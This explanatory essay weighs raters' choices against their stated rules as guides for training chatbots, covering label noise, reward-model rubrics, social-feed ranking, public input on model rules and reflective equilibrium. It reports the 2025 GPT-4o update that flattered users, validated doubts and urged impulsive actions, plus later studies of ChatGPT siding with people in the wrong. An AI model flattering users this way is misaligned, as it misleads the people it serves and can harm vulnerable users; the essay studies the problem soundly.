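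The order of the evidence could affect the invented rater in the same way. If the developer first shows the rater a pick that favored a padded, repetitive long answer, the rater may reject "prefer the longer answer" and dismiss the remaining picks as mistakes too. If the first pick is a long answer with a vital safety warning, the same rater may accept the rule. The experiments tested moral principles, so the size of any such effect on rules about style is unknown.

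People's moral choices can also change from one session to the next, even when the order and wording stay the same. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes this as a problem for computational methods of learning what people value. If a rater's choices change between sessions, the rule that software infers from them may change too. The returning PRISM participants seemed more consistent, but they were approving old text they could see, which is easier than repeating an answer without seeing it.

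### Labels have the same weaknesses

These findings don't give a developer reason to trust raters' picks over their rejection of a rule, because the evidence of unreliability applies to both. The inconsistent scores in PRISM are themselves feedback data, and the passers-by who denied the effect of position had let position influence their choice. If a rater built the preference on the spot, the label records that preference just as the later explanation does.

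Choice blindness is an exception because it casts more doubt on what people say after a choice than on the choice itself. Wu swapped the answers only after participants had picked one, so a real dataset would still contain their original picks.

Labels also have an advantage in numbers. Suppose the invented rater preferred the longer answer in most pairs but clicked the wrong button in 15% of them, at random. If t is the share of pairs in which the rater really preferred the longer answer, then

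0.85 × t + 0.15 × (1 − t) = 0.75

which gives a t of about 0.86, or roughly 34 of the 40 pairs. Random slips would therefore have made the preference for length look weaker than it was, and they are very unlikely to have produced it. A systematic influence is different. If the rater had no opinion about half of the pairs and always settled those by picking the longer answer, length would look like a strong preference, and collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident of it.

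Random errors still matter in training. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing the labels on randomly chosen pairs. Reversing 10% reduced a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. With half of the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which answers people preferred, yet the small model's scores still correlated with length at 0.39. A reward model's preference for long answers may therefore come partly from the model itself, and a rater who denies following that rule could be right.

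If the developer asks for an endorsement only once, no other answers can offset a careless "yes", which could determine how the developer treats all 40 labels. The developer should therefore collect several answers about each important rule, and vary the questions enough to expose a rater who agrees with everything.

### Checks on a "yes"

Mixing false rules in with the inferred ones would show how readily raters accept a description of themselves. The psychologist Norman Maier did something similar with a puzzle in which people had to get hold of two hanging cords at once. He gave them a helpful hint by setting one cord swinging, but he first showed some of them a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. According to Nisbett and Wilson, everyone who saw both hints said that the useless one had helped and denied that the real one had.

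Suppose 80% of raters accept the rules that software inferred from their picks, and 60% accept equally plausible rules that don't fit their picks. If people who don't recognise a rule accept both kinds at the same rate, the share who really recognise their own rule is

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50

so an apparent acceptance rate of 80% would shrink to 50%. The false rules must sound as reasonable as the real ones, or the comparison will measure only how attractive they are.

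This check works for the question "does this describe your picks?" but not for "should this govern the chatbot?", because a rater can sincerely want a chatbot to favour accurate answers even if accuracy didn't affect their picks. For the second question, a better test is whether the rater also endorses the opposite rule, as with the control axioms in the economics experiments. However, a rater may sensibly accept both rules if they can say when each should apply.

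The developer could also ask outsiders who have never seen the rater's picks to guess which rules describe those picks. If the outsiders do as well as the rater, the rater's recognition shows only that the rules are plausible. This comparison applies Nisbett and Wilson's test of self-knowledge to rules.

Repeating the question later would help identify answers that raters make up on the spot. For ordinary labels, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answer. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. For more demanding work, they recommend asking again after one or two weeks. A developer could do the same with rules, hiding the earlier answer so that raters don't just confirm it. Raters who agree with everything would pass this check, so it works best if they are also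 shown false or opposite rules.

Rewording can catch them too, as long as the meaning stays the same. "Prefer the longer answer" can be compared with "prefer the answer with more words", but not with "prefer the more detailed answer", because an answer can be long without being detailed. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly warn that adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy makes the rater judge a second thing. The developer should also change the order of the example picks from one rater to the next, and show both answers in each pair with the chosen one marked, so that raters don't have to rely on memory.

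The most informative check may be to have raters make new choices to which the rule gives a clear answer. Ghafouri and colleagues propose forced trade-offs to test whether people's abstract principles predict their concrete judgements. The invented rater who accepted "prefer the longer answer" could judge new pairs in which the longer answer adds only repetition. If the rater keeps choosing the shorter answers, the rule needs an exception, even though the rater endorsed it. This would also guard against accepting a rule just because people like it, as they liked the film summaries that predicted their choices no better. A rater could still decide that the new choices were mistakes and keep the rule.

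Even a rater who passes all these checks may understand the rule differently from the developer. Someone who always takes "complete" to mean "long" will give the same answers each week, so asking again won't reveal the misunderstanding. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. An interviewer could show this rater a long answer that leaves out the main point and ask whether it is complete.

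## What AI companies and platforms do when ratings and stated wishes differ

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't interview each of them about what they mean by "complete". It can collect quick signals, such as thumbs-up clicks, but its staff then have to interpret them. In April 2025, OpenAI misinterpreted such signals and had to withdraw a ChatGPT update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

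On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One user pitched a joke business, a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

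OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals that measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behavior. Staff choose how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

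An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone touching the primary signal. Suppose that

total reward = primary score + w × user-feedback score

and that a candid answer about the cereal cafe scores 2.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 1.0 and 2.0. If w is 0.5, the candid answer wins by 2.25 to 2.0. If w is 1, the flattering answer wins by 3.0 to 2.5, and training makes flattery more likely.

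The thumbs data probably contributed, but OpenAI made several changes at once, including to how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said more definitely that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with that of other users. People preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said before the release that it felt off and was too eager to validate people. Although the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI released the update based on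 the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

### Liking an answer and disliking the habit

The complaints don't show that people rejected a rule implied by their own clicks, because those who complained about the update may not have been those who liked it in testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. Nobody asked the people who had clicked thumbs-up whether they accepted a rule such as "prefer answers that flatter me".

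One person can have both reactions. A reporter for Fortune (2025) had asked ChatGPT for comments on outlines and received praise for "great instincts". The compliments felt good until the reporter began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. This worry was about ChatGPT's answers as a whole, while a thumbs-up applies to only one. It resembles the wishes that Flanigan and Si showed can't appear in any single comparison. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

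In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold, felt that they had lost a friend, and wanted the warmth back. OpenAI later let users choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". This setting lets people say what general manner they want from the chatbot, which they can't do with a thumbs-up. But someone who chooses "friendly" may want a kind tone without wanting the chatbot to agree when they are wrong.

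Even a sincere endorsement might not settle what the company should do. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Not all of the cases involved the version that OpenAI withdrew, and the reporting doesn't establish how much sycophancy contributed to each. Still, a company that knows of such cases has a reason to limit validation even for people who say they want it.

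### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It did not promise to stop training on user feedback. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

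In December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Wall Street Journal). They report that GPT-4o had learned partly from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these signals didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they raised daily use by what one employee called a "wow" amount. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects.

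Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public voting site. Movva and colleagues found that refusals tended to lose there, even when the refusal was correct. A company that aims for first place on the site has a commercial reason to satisfy the voters' choices, whether or not the voters would defend them.

Sycophancy persists. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) examined replies collected from ChatGPT in April and May 2026 to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. Two people checked 100 replies to writers whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. One judged that 63% of the replies validated the writer and 31% accepted the writer's framing of the dispute. The other's figures were 58% and 36%.

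A reply can acknowledge someone's feelings and still tell them they behaved badly, so validation isn't always a fault. An AI judge also found sycophancy more often than either person did. It found validation in 72% of the replies and acceptance of the framing in 53%, so a company that relies on automated tests may overestimate the problem. The figures can't show whether training on user feedback caused the behaviour.

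### The rules in OpenAI's reward models

In March 2026, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI published *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, which describes a method for finding out what a reward model has learned from users. They had one language model write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and a second use each rubric to judge pairs of answers. They rewarded the first model for rubrics that brought the second model's probabilities close to the reward model's, and repeated this for up to 1,000 steps.

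They applied it to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for ordinary users rewarded concrete products such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them. It also favoured accepting the user's premise over questioning it, and a confident tone that confirmed the user's view. The experts' rubric penalised invented details, false claims to have carried out an action and excessive validation.

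This fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, a connection Sodhi and colleagues also make. But the two groups judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast between them doesn't reflect taste alone.

The rubric also describes the reward model better than it describes the users. On the ordinary users' data, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on people's own choices. The researchers think the reward model smooths out noise in human choices. If so, a user who saw the rubric could fairly object that it makes them seem more consistent than they are.

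Sodhi and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "not automatically human intent". They suggest using rubrics to decide which learned preferences to keep and which to suppress. Under that proposal, the company's researchers would judge the rules, and users would have no say. Sodhi and colleagues say they don't yet know how reliably editing a rubric would change the behaviour of a model trained on it.

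### What Twitter showed people and what they wanted

Social media companies have faced the same conflict for longer, because their ranking algorithms commonly learn from clicks, shares and likes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the feeds that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm produced for users with feeds that showed the newest posts first, and surveyed the users about the posts.

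The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, but it did a poor job of giving users the political content they said they wanted. It amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

This comes closer to testing endorsement than the GPT-4o episode does, because people judged posts that an algorithm had picked for them personally. But they were still judging the posts rather than a rule. The algorithm also draws on what other people do, so a user could reject its selection without rejecting any of their own choices.

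An earlier version of the paper explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it could also reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already share, because users may sincerely ask for fewer posts from their opponents. Whether following those requests improves the feed depends partly on the effects on public debate, which no individual user was asked to judge.

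In a later field experiment, researchers designed a feed algorithm that didn't rely on clicks or individual requests. It gave less prominence to people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive discussion more likely. The researchers compared it with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one, analysed about 20 million posts over two months, and surveyed participants every week. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the new feed reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. So a platform may not have to choose between engagement and stated wishes, though here the researchers decided what counted as better.

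### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI has also asked the public about its written rules, in a roundabout way. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and compared their rankings of answers with the Model Spec. The process had five steps:

1. Researchers wrote prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each one, they generated three answers reflecting different opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o.
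2. Each participant ranked the four answers by personal preference and explained the ranking, for between 5 and 20 prompts.
3. A language model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.
4. Researchers looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned them into proposed changes to the Spec.
5. OpenAI staff reviewed the proposals and adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

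Participants agreed with the Ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is encouraging for OpenAI, but it doesn't mean people endorsed 80% of the Spec. They never read it, and they could have put the same answer first for different reasons. The Ranker had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, so it might have predicted many of the rankings without the Spec, much as GPT-4o predicted the AlpacaEval labels without any extracted rules. Running the Ranker without the Spec, or with an altered one, would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

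Some of the choices were also easy. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Two answers left the decision to the individual, one defended beef as part of people's heritage, and one insisted that everyone should give it up. Of the 14 participants who ranked them, 13 put one of the first two at the top or tied the two for first. A ranker could match most of those choices by doing little more than marking down preachy answers.

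Participants ranked the answers again by what would be best for the world. On the beef prompt, six of the 14 changed their order at least slightly. One person put the heritage answer first as a personal preference and last for the world. A single prompt can't show how common this is, but it shows that a rater can like an answer without wanting it to become the standard. The Spec governs everybody's ChatGPT, so the second ranking seems the better comparison for it, but OpenAI used the first for its 80% figure.

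The prompts may also have been unfamiliar, since in 41% of assessments participants said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot such a question. However, participants spent a median of about 22 minutes on each prompt, so their judgements were far more careful than a click on a thumbs-up button.

### From disagreements to proposed rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into rules. In the automated one, a language model read the rankings and explanations, proposed a change to the Spec and had the Ranker apply the new wording. The program kept proposals that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI ran one version on large batches of conversations and another on a single conversation at a time, and both produced many of the same proposals.

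In the other, a researcher read the material as a whole and proposed the changes. A language model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would value a model that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read everything if the company consulted far more people.

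The second method's check is closer to endorsement because it relies on people's reasons as well as on how well a rule fits their rankings. Both methods still require someone to generalise. A person might write that an answer about a conspiracy theory was condescending, and a researcher or a program could turn this into "don't criticise conspiracy theories" or "criticise them politely". Both rules fit the explanation, but the person might accept only the second.

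OpenAI acknowledged that it did not ask the participants to review the final proposals. It said that establishing the ground truth would require asking people directly about each change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

OpenAI also had reasons to reject some of what participants wanted. Its reviewers considered risks that no one could see from a single conversation, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a large scale. Participants had judged erotic content, for instance, without being asked to weigh it against the safety of children. This is a good reason not to adopt a popular rule automatically, but also a reason to go back to the participants with the missing considerations, since some might have changed their minds.

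### Criteria from the people who ranked the answers

After ranking each set of answers, the same participants rated each of six criteria for a good response from -10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these ratings for 986 prompts in *CoVal*, with about 15,000 criteria in all.

CoVal thus reverses the usual order of rule extraction. People first state what they want, and the researchers then have to check whether it fits the choices. Each criterion applies to one prompt, so participants could judge it while looking at real answers. For a question about universal basic income, they wanted arguments on both sides, evidence from trials and no hint that poorer people are lazy.

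To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up a contribution from every criterion it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rated +8 on average contributes 8 × 2 = 16. One that a single participant wrote and rated +10 contributes 10. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score for that prompt. They also made a shorter list for each prompt, usually four popular criteria that don't conflict, and weighted them equally.

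The researchers tested the scores on new answers to 140 prompts. For each prompt, they took the answer people had ranked highest and had a language model rewrite it twice, once to meet more of the criteria and once simply to be clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people ranked the three versions, 685 from the original study and 297 new.

| Share of comparisons on which the scores matched people | All criteria | Short list |
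|---|---|---|
| Original answers, crowd's ordering | 61% | 58% |
| New answers, crowd's ordering | 75% | 76% |
| New answers, individual choices | a little over 60% | a little over 60% |

The last row looks weak, but nobody can predict individual choices well if people disagree with one another. Hitzig and colleagues therefore use agreement between raters as the benchmark, meaning how often two people who judged the same pair of answers chose the same winner. Their other results allow a rough estimate of it. Suppose that, on every pair, a share m of raters sides with the majority. The scores pick the majority's favourite 75% of the time, so the chance that they match a randomly chosen rater is

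0.75 × m + 0.25 × (1 − m)

If "a little over 60%" means 61%, then m is 0.72, and two randomly chosen raters would agree with probability 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%. On this estimate, the criteria predicted a person's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have, and less well than the majority's choice, which would have been right 72% of the time. The calculation is approximate because some majorities are larger than others and the crowd's ordering comes from average ranks.

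The first row of the table bears more directly on endorsement, because the same people ranked the original answers and rated the criteria. Their pooled criteria matched their pooled rankings on only 61% of comparisons, or about four of the six pairs in each set. People evidently cared about things that the criteria left out, or gave the criteria different weights when they ranked. The two sets of answers differed in number and in the spread of their scores, so the gap between 61% and 75% doesn't show that people became more consistent.

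On those original answers, the company's rules seem to have matched people's rankings better than those people's own criteria did. The comparison is loose because the two studies may not count agreement in the same way. The Ranker also evaluated each answer as a whole, whereas CoVal's scores are sums of separate ratings. Such a sum may miss that a person can want evidence, balance and brevity and still prefer an answer with none of them to a rude one.

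The pooled scores also can't show whether each participant's criteria match their own rankings. OpenAI has released both sets of data for each participant, so other researchers could check. They would need to allow for the six ready-made criteria, which may have suggested concerns that participants wouldn't have raised themselves.

Asking people for criteria doesn't remove the bias towards length either. The full list for the question on basic income asks for trials, statistics, historical examples, a short history of the idea and a discussion of incentives to work. Each request is reasonable, but Hitzig and colleagues note that an answer would have to be overly long to satisfy a full list. The invented rater could endorse every item on such a list and still dislike the resulting answer. The researchers therefore recommend the scores mainly for diagnosis and research, and warn that a model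 trained to maximise them might produce long answers that cover the criteria mechanically.

### Voting on statements before seeing answers

Collective Constitutional AI used votes on general statements about how an AI should behave, rather than comparisons between answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran it in 2023 with about 1,000 American adults. Participants voted on an online platform called Polis, where they could also add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

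The researchers kept statements with broad support across groups that tended to vote differently. They merged near-duplicates and rewrote the rest as training instructions in the form "Choose the response that...". About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. A model trained on it did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias.

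These voters endorse statements directly, which is a clear advantage over OpenAI's proposals, though their endorsement may not extend to the researchers' rewording. But people voted without seeing how a statement would change a chatbot's answers. Someone who voted for balanced information might be annoyed to get both sides of a question they consider settled. OpenAI's participants had the reverse problem, since they saw particular answers but not the general rules inferred from their rankings. Researchers could show voters pairs of answers where a popular statement decides the winner, and ask whether they still support the statement.

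## Arguments over whether choices, statements or reflection should guide training

If people's judgements of general statements conflict with their judgements of particular answers, a developer can't decide which to train on by collecting more of either. The developer needs a reason to trust one over the other, and economists and philosophers debated such reasons long before chatbots existed.

### The case for choices

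The main argument for training on choices is that they reveal trade-offs that statements can leave out. Anyone can say that they want answers to be accurate, brief, warm and thorough, but someone who has to pick between a thorough answer and a brief one shows which quality they would give up. CoVal's participants could endorse a long list of reasonable criteria for one prompt because nobody made them drop any.

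Choices can also convey standards that people struggle to put into words. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who say human feedback is valuable for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

The argument about cheap talk is weaker for raters than for shoppers. A shopper who buys the expensive bread has less money afterwards and has to eat the bread. A rater who picks the longer answer earns the same fee and never has to use the answer, so the pick has almost as few consequences for the rater as a statement would. It still forces the rater to rank the two answers.

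Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that a choice can come from something other than a preference. Suppose two suspects would each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both informed. Two suspects who keep quiet out of duty behave exactly as if each cared about the other's sentence. Similarly, a rater who picks an answer because the company's instructions favour it gives the same label as a rater who picks it because they like it.

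Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, list five conditions under which people's choices are likely to depart from their real interests. People may accept a default passively, face complex options, have little experience of the options, be influenced by marketing, or choose between options whose effects arrive at different times. The first condition doesn't apply to raters, who choose actively, but the others often do. Long technical answers are hard to check, raters may know nothing about the topic, and fluent writing makes an answer more appealing, as marketing does for a product. Raters also enjoy flattery immediately, while any harm from it comes later.

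### Choices without the mistakes

A developer could keep choices as the standard but exclude unreliable ones. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose setting aside choices when independent evidence suggests that the person misunderstood the options, then comparing options using only the remaining choices. In their strictest test, one option counts as better only if the person never picks the other when both are available.

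The invented rater judged 12 pairs in which the longer answer was the less complete one, and picked the longer answer in 7 of them. Suppose the developer finds from its logs that the rater made 5 of those 7 picks within a few seconds, too fast to have read both answers. Excluding them reverses the pattern, with 5 picks for the more complete answer and 2 for the longer one, and nobody has to ask the rater about a rule. But the strict test would still be inconclusive, because the remaining picks point both ways. Someone would also have to decide where to set the time cutoff.

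Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid claims about hidden preferences, but many other economists say they are reconstructing what a person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they find implausible as psychology and as philosophy. If there is no inner agent, correcting a person's reasoning errors need not uncover a preference.

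A rater might prefer chatty answers in the morning and brisk ones in the evening. Neither preference rests on a factual or logical error, so better reasoning wouldn't show which is the real one. A developer who averages the two, or counts only the morning's choices, decides for the rater how much each preference should count.

One reply is that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases the correction on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how well the person reasons. On that view, the developer would look for a set of preferences that fits the rater's other attitudes. The rater's opinion of the rule "prefer the longer answer" is one of those attitudes, so the developer would have to ask about it.

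### The case for statements

The best argument for statements is that people care about things that no single choice can reveal. Flanigan and Si's example of Ana and Ben showed this for equality, and the surveys on self-driving cars showed that people forced to choose between men and women may want neither to have priority. A statement can express both wishes. Other people can also read it and object before anyone trains a model on it, which they can't do with a set of labels.

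But people who state a principle rarely specify how much of one good thing to give up for another. They can easily accept both "be honest" and "be kind", but the two can conflict when a user asks for an opinion of a bad poem. The survey by Bell and colleagues also suggests that people agree to nearly any principle that sounds good. To find out what someone means by a principle, a developer has to show them cases and ask for their judgements, and so relies on their choices again.

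### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a method that lets people revise either their rules or their judgments about particular cases when the two conflict. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who used it in the 1950s to explain what justifies a rule of inference. Goodman argued that people drop a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. When the rules and inferences agree, they support each other. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in 1971 and named the result reflective equilibrium.

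According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the process usually starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the result. Rawls also allowed people to discard judgements they made with hesitation. Many comparison labels would fail these conditions, because a rater may know little about the subject, and one paid per task gains by finishing quickly.

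Some philosophers would include doubtful judgements at the start of reflection. They argue that reflection, if it works, should remove the bad ones, and that filtering earlier might discard a hesitant judgement that turns out to be right. A developer who took this view would keep the rater's hasty choices but expect the rater to change more of them.

Narrow reflective equilibrium fits principles to a person's initial judgements and allows only small corrections to those judgements. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares it to writing a grammar that describes what a speaker already finds correct. Rule-extraction software similarly fits rules to a person's judgements, but it never corrects them.

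In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and may revise any judgement. A rater who likes "prefer the more complete answer" would have to compare it with "prefer the answer the user can act on", and look at evidence about whether people read long answers to the end. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process, so in practice wide reflective equilibrium is a goal to work towards.

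### A formula for going back and forth

Critics have complained that the method is too vague to follow. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, respond with a version that a computer can run. A person starts with a set of commitments, C₀, which are sentences they accept. At any later stage they hold commitments C and a theory T, which is a set of principles. The model scores this combination as

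Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

where the three weights add up to 1. Account is high if the principles imply the person's commitments and little else. Systematicity is high if a few principles imply a great many sentences. Faithfulness falls when the person gives up an initial commitment, but adding new ones costs nothing.

The computer finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always stops because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

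In one example, a person accepts four sentences, one of which implies that another is false. A single principle implies three of them, so the process adopts that principle and drops the fourth. In another example, five sentences are evenly split between two incompatible principles. The two best end states are equally good, and a random choice during the process determines which one the person reaches. Similarly, a rater whose picks are evenly divided could reflect sensibly and end up endorsing either of two rules.

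In most of their examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. From 500 random starting points, the process reached a best possible state 95% of the time. The model covers narrow equilibrium, although Beisbart and colleagues explain how to add background theories. It doesn't determine what the weights should be. Some philosophers object that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and others that it lets people abandon too much, but in the model both objections are about the weight on faithfulness.

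### The rater revises 40 picks

Suppose the hypothetical rater sees both inferred rules, rejects "prefer the longer answer" and accepts "prefer the more complete answer". The accepted rule fits only 28 of the 40 picks. In the other 12, the rater chose the less complete answer, which was the longer one in 7 cases and the shorter one in 5.

The rater rereads the 7 pairs, decides that length had passed for thoroughness each time, and changes all 7 picks.

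| | Picks that fit "longer" | Picks that fit "more complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Original picks | 30 | 28 |
| After changing the 7 | 23 | 35 |
| After changing the other 5 too | 28 | 40 |

After the first revision, none of the labels rank a longer answer above a more complete one, so the disputed pairs no longer contain a preference for length that training could amplify.

The last 5 conflicts are harder because length can't explain them. The rater may find that they missed something and change these picks as well, or they may stand by them. Perhaps each user had asked a yes-or-no question, and the fuller answer didn't say "yes" until its third paragraph. In that case, the rule needs an exception, such as "prefer the more complete answer, unless the user wants a quick one".

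That exception could conflict with some of the picks that fitted the simpler rule, so the rater has to check those too. The developer should also test it on new pairs, because an exception written to cover five picks will fit those five even if it doesn't describe a standard the rater holds.

A simplified version of the formal model shows how much depends on the weights. Let account be the share of the 40 picks that fit the rule, and faithfulness the share that the rater leaves alone. If the rule stays the same, changing one conflicting pick alters the score by

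(α₁ − α₃) / 40

With account weighted at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10, every change raises the score, so the rater should change all 12 picks, including the 5 they had good reasons for. If faithfulness weighed more than account, the rater should change none. Beisbart and colleagues use more complicated measures but also leave out how firmly a person holds each commitment, which they acknowledge real reflection would consider. If raters marked the strength of each preference, as Anthropic's early raters did, they could reconsider the weak picks first and give up a strong one only for a very good reason.

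Real raters might not be so tidy, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often left such conflicts unresolved.

### Coherent and wrong

A rater can bring their rules and judgments into agreement and still settle on a bad rule. Stich and Nisbett made this objection to Goodman in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). The standard example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black becomes more likely after a run of reds on a fair roulette wheel. Someone may accept this rule and every inference that follows from it. Because their rules and inferences agree, Goodman's account implies that the rule is justified, although it is invalid.

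For a rater, the equivalent might be "prefer the answer that sounds more certain". The rater has noticed that people who know their subject tend to speak confidently, and has picked confident answers throughout. The rule and the choices agree, so there is no conflict to resolve, but a model trained on these labels would learn to sound certain even when it was wrong.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the objection applies mainly to its narrow form. In wide equilibrium, the gambler also has to consider probability theory, which gives an independent reason to reject the rule. The developer could likewise give raters an independent reason to reconsider their rule by showing them confident answers alongside a fact-checker's corrections, and many would probably then change it.

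The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that we can accept that someone reflected conscientiously and still deny that their conclusion is justified. That seems right, but then the developer needs another standard for deciding when to overrule a rater. Stich argues in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that reflective equilibrium can't settle which of several ways of thinking is better.

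The objection is much stronger for some rules than others. A rule about confidence can be wrong because it leads to false answers, but it is hard to see how a preference for longer answers could be wrong in the same way, at least if the person who prefers them is the one reading them.

A related complaint is that wide reflective equilibrium has almost no content. If someone points out that emotion or the order of cases distorts our judgements, its defenders simply add that finding to the list of things to consider. They see this openness as a strength, but it is also a practical problem for developers, because the method doesn't specify when a rater has considered enough.

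### Reflective equilibrium for language models

Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that AI companies already follow something like this method without naming it. In his comparison, the text a model first learns from contains society's unfiltered opinions, raters' labels are the considered judgements, and constitutions and the model's learned behaviour correspond to principles. Ethics, law and psychology supply the background theories.

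Brophy's main criticism of Constitutional AI is that it uses principles to correct the model's answers but doesn't use troublesome answers to correct the principles. He proposes software that looks for contradictions between a model's judgements and its constitution, with a human review of the constitution when the same conflict keeps recurring. Anthropic has since rewritten its constitution, but Brophy wants difficult cases to trigger such changes.

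Brophy's proposals are untested, and his comparison makes the labels look better than they are, since many don't meet Rawls's conditions. He also concedes that a language model has no convictions to adjust, so the designers do the reflecting. The raters then supply judgements about cases, and someone else decides which judgements to give up. Movva and colleagues did this when they reversed the votes against refusals. Some political philosophers work the same way, using the public's verdicts on cases while doing the theorising themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is difficult because judgements and principles are supposed to adjust to each other, but here they belong to different people.

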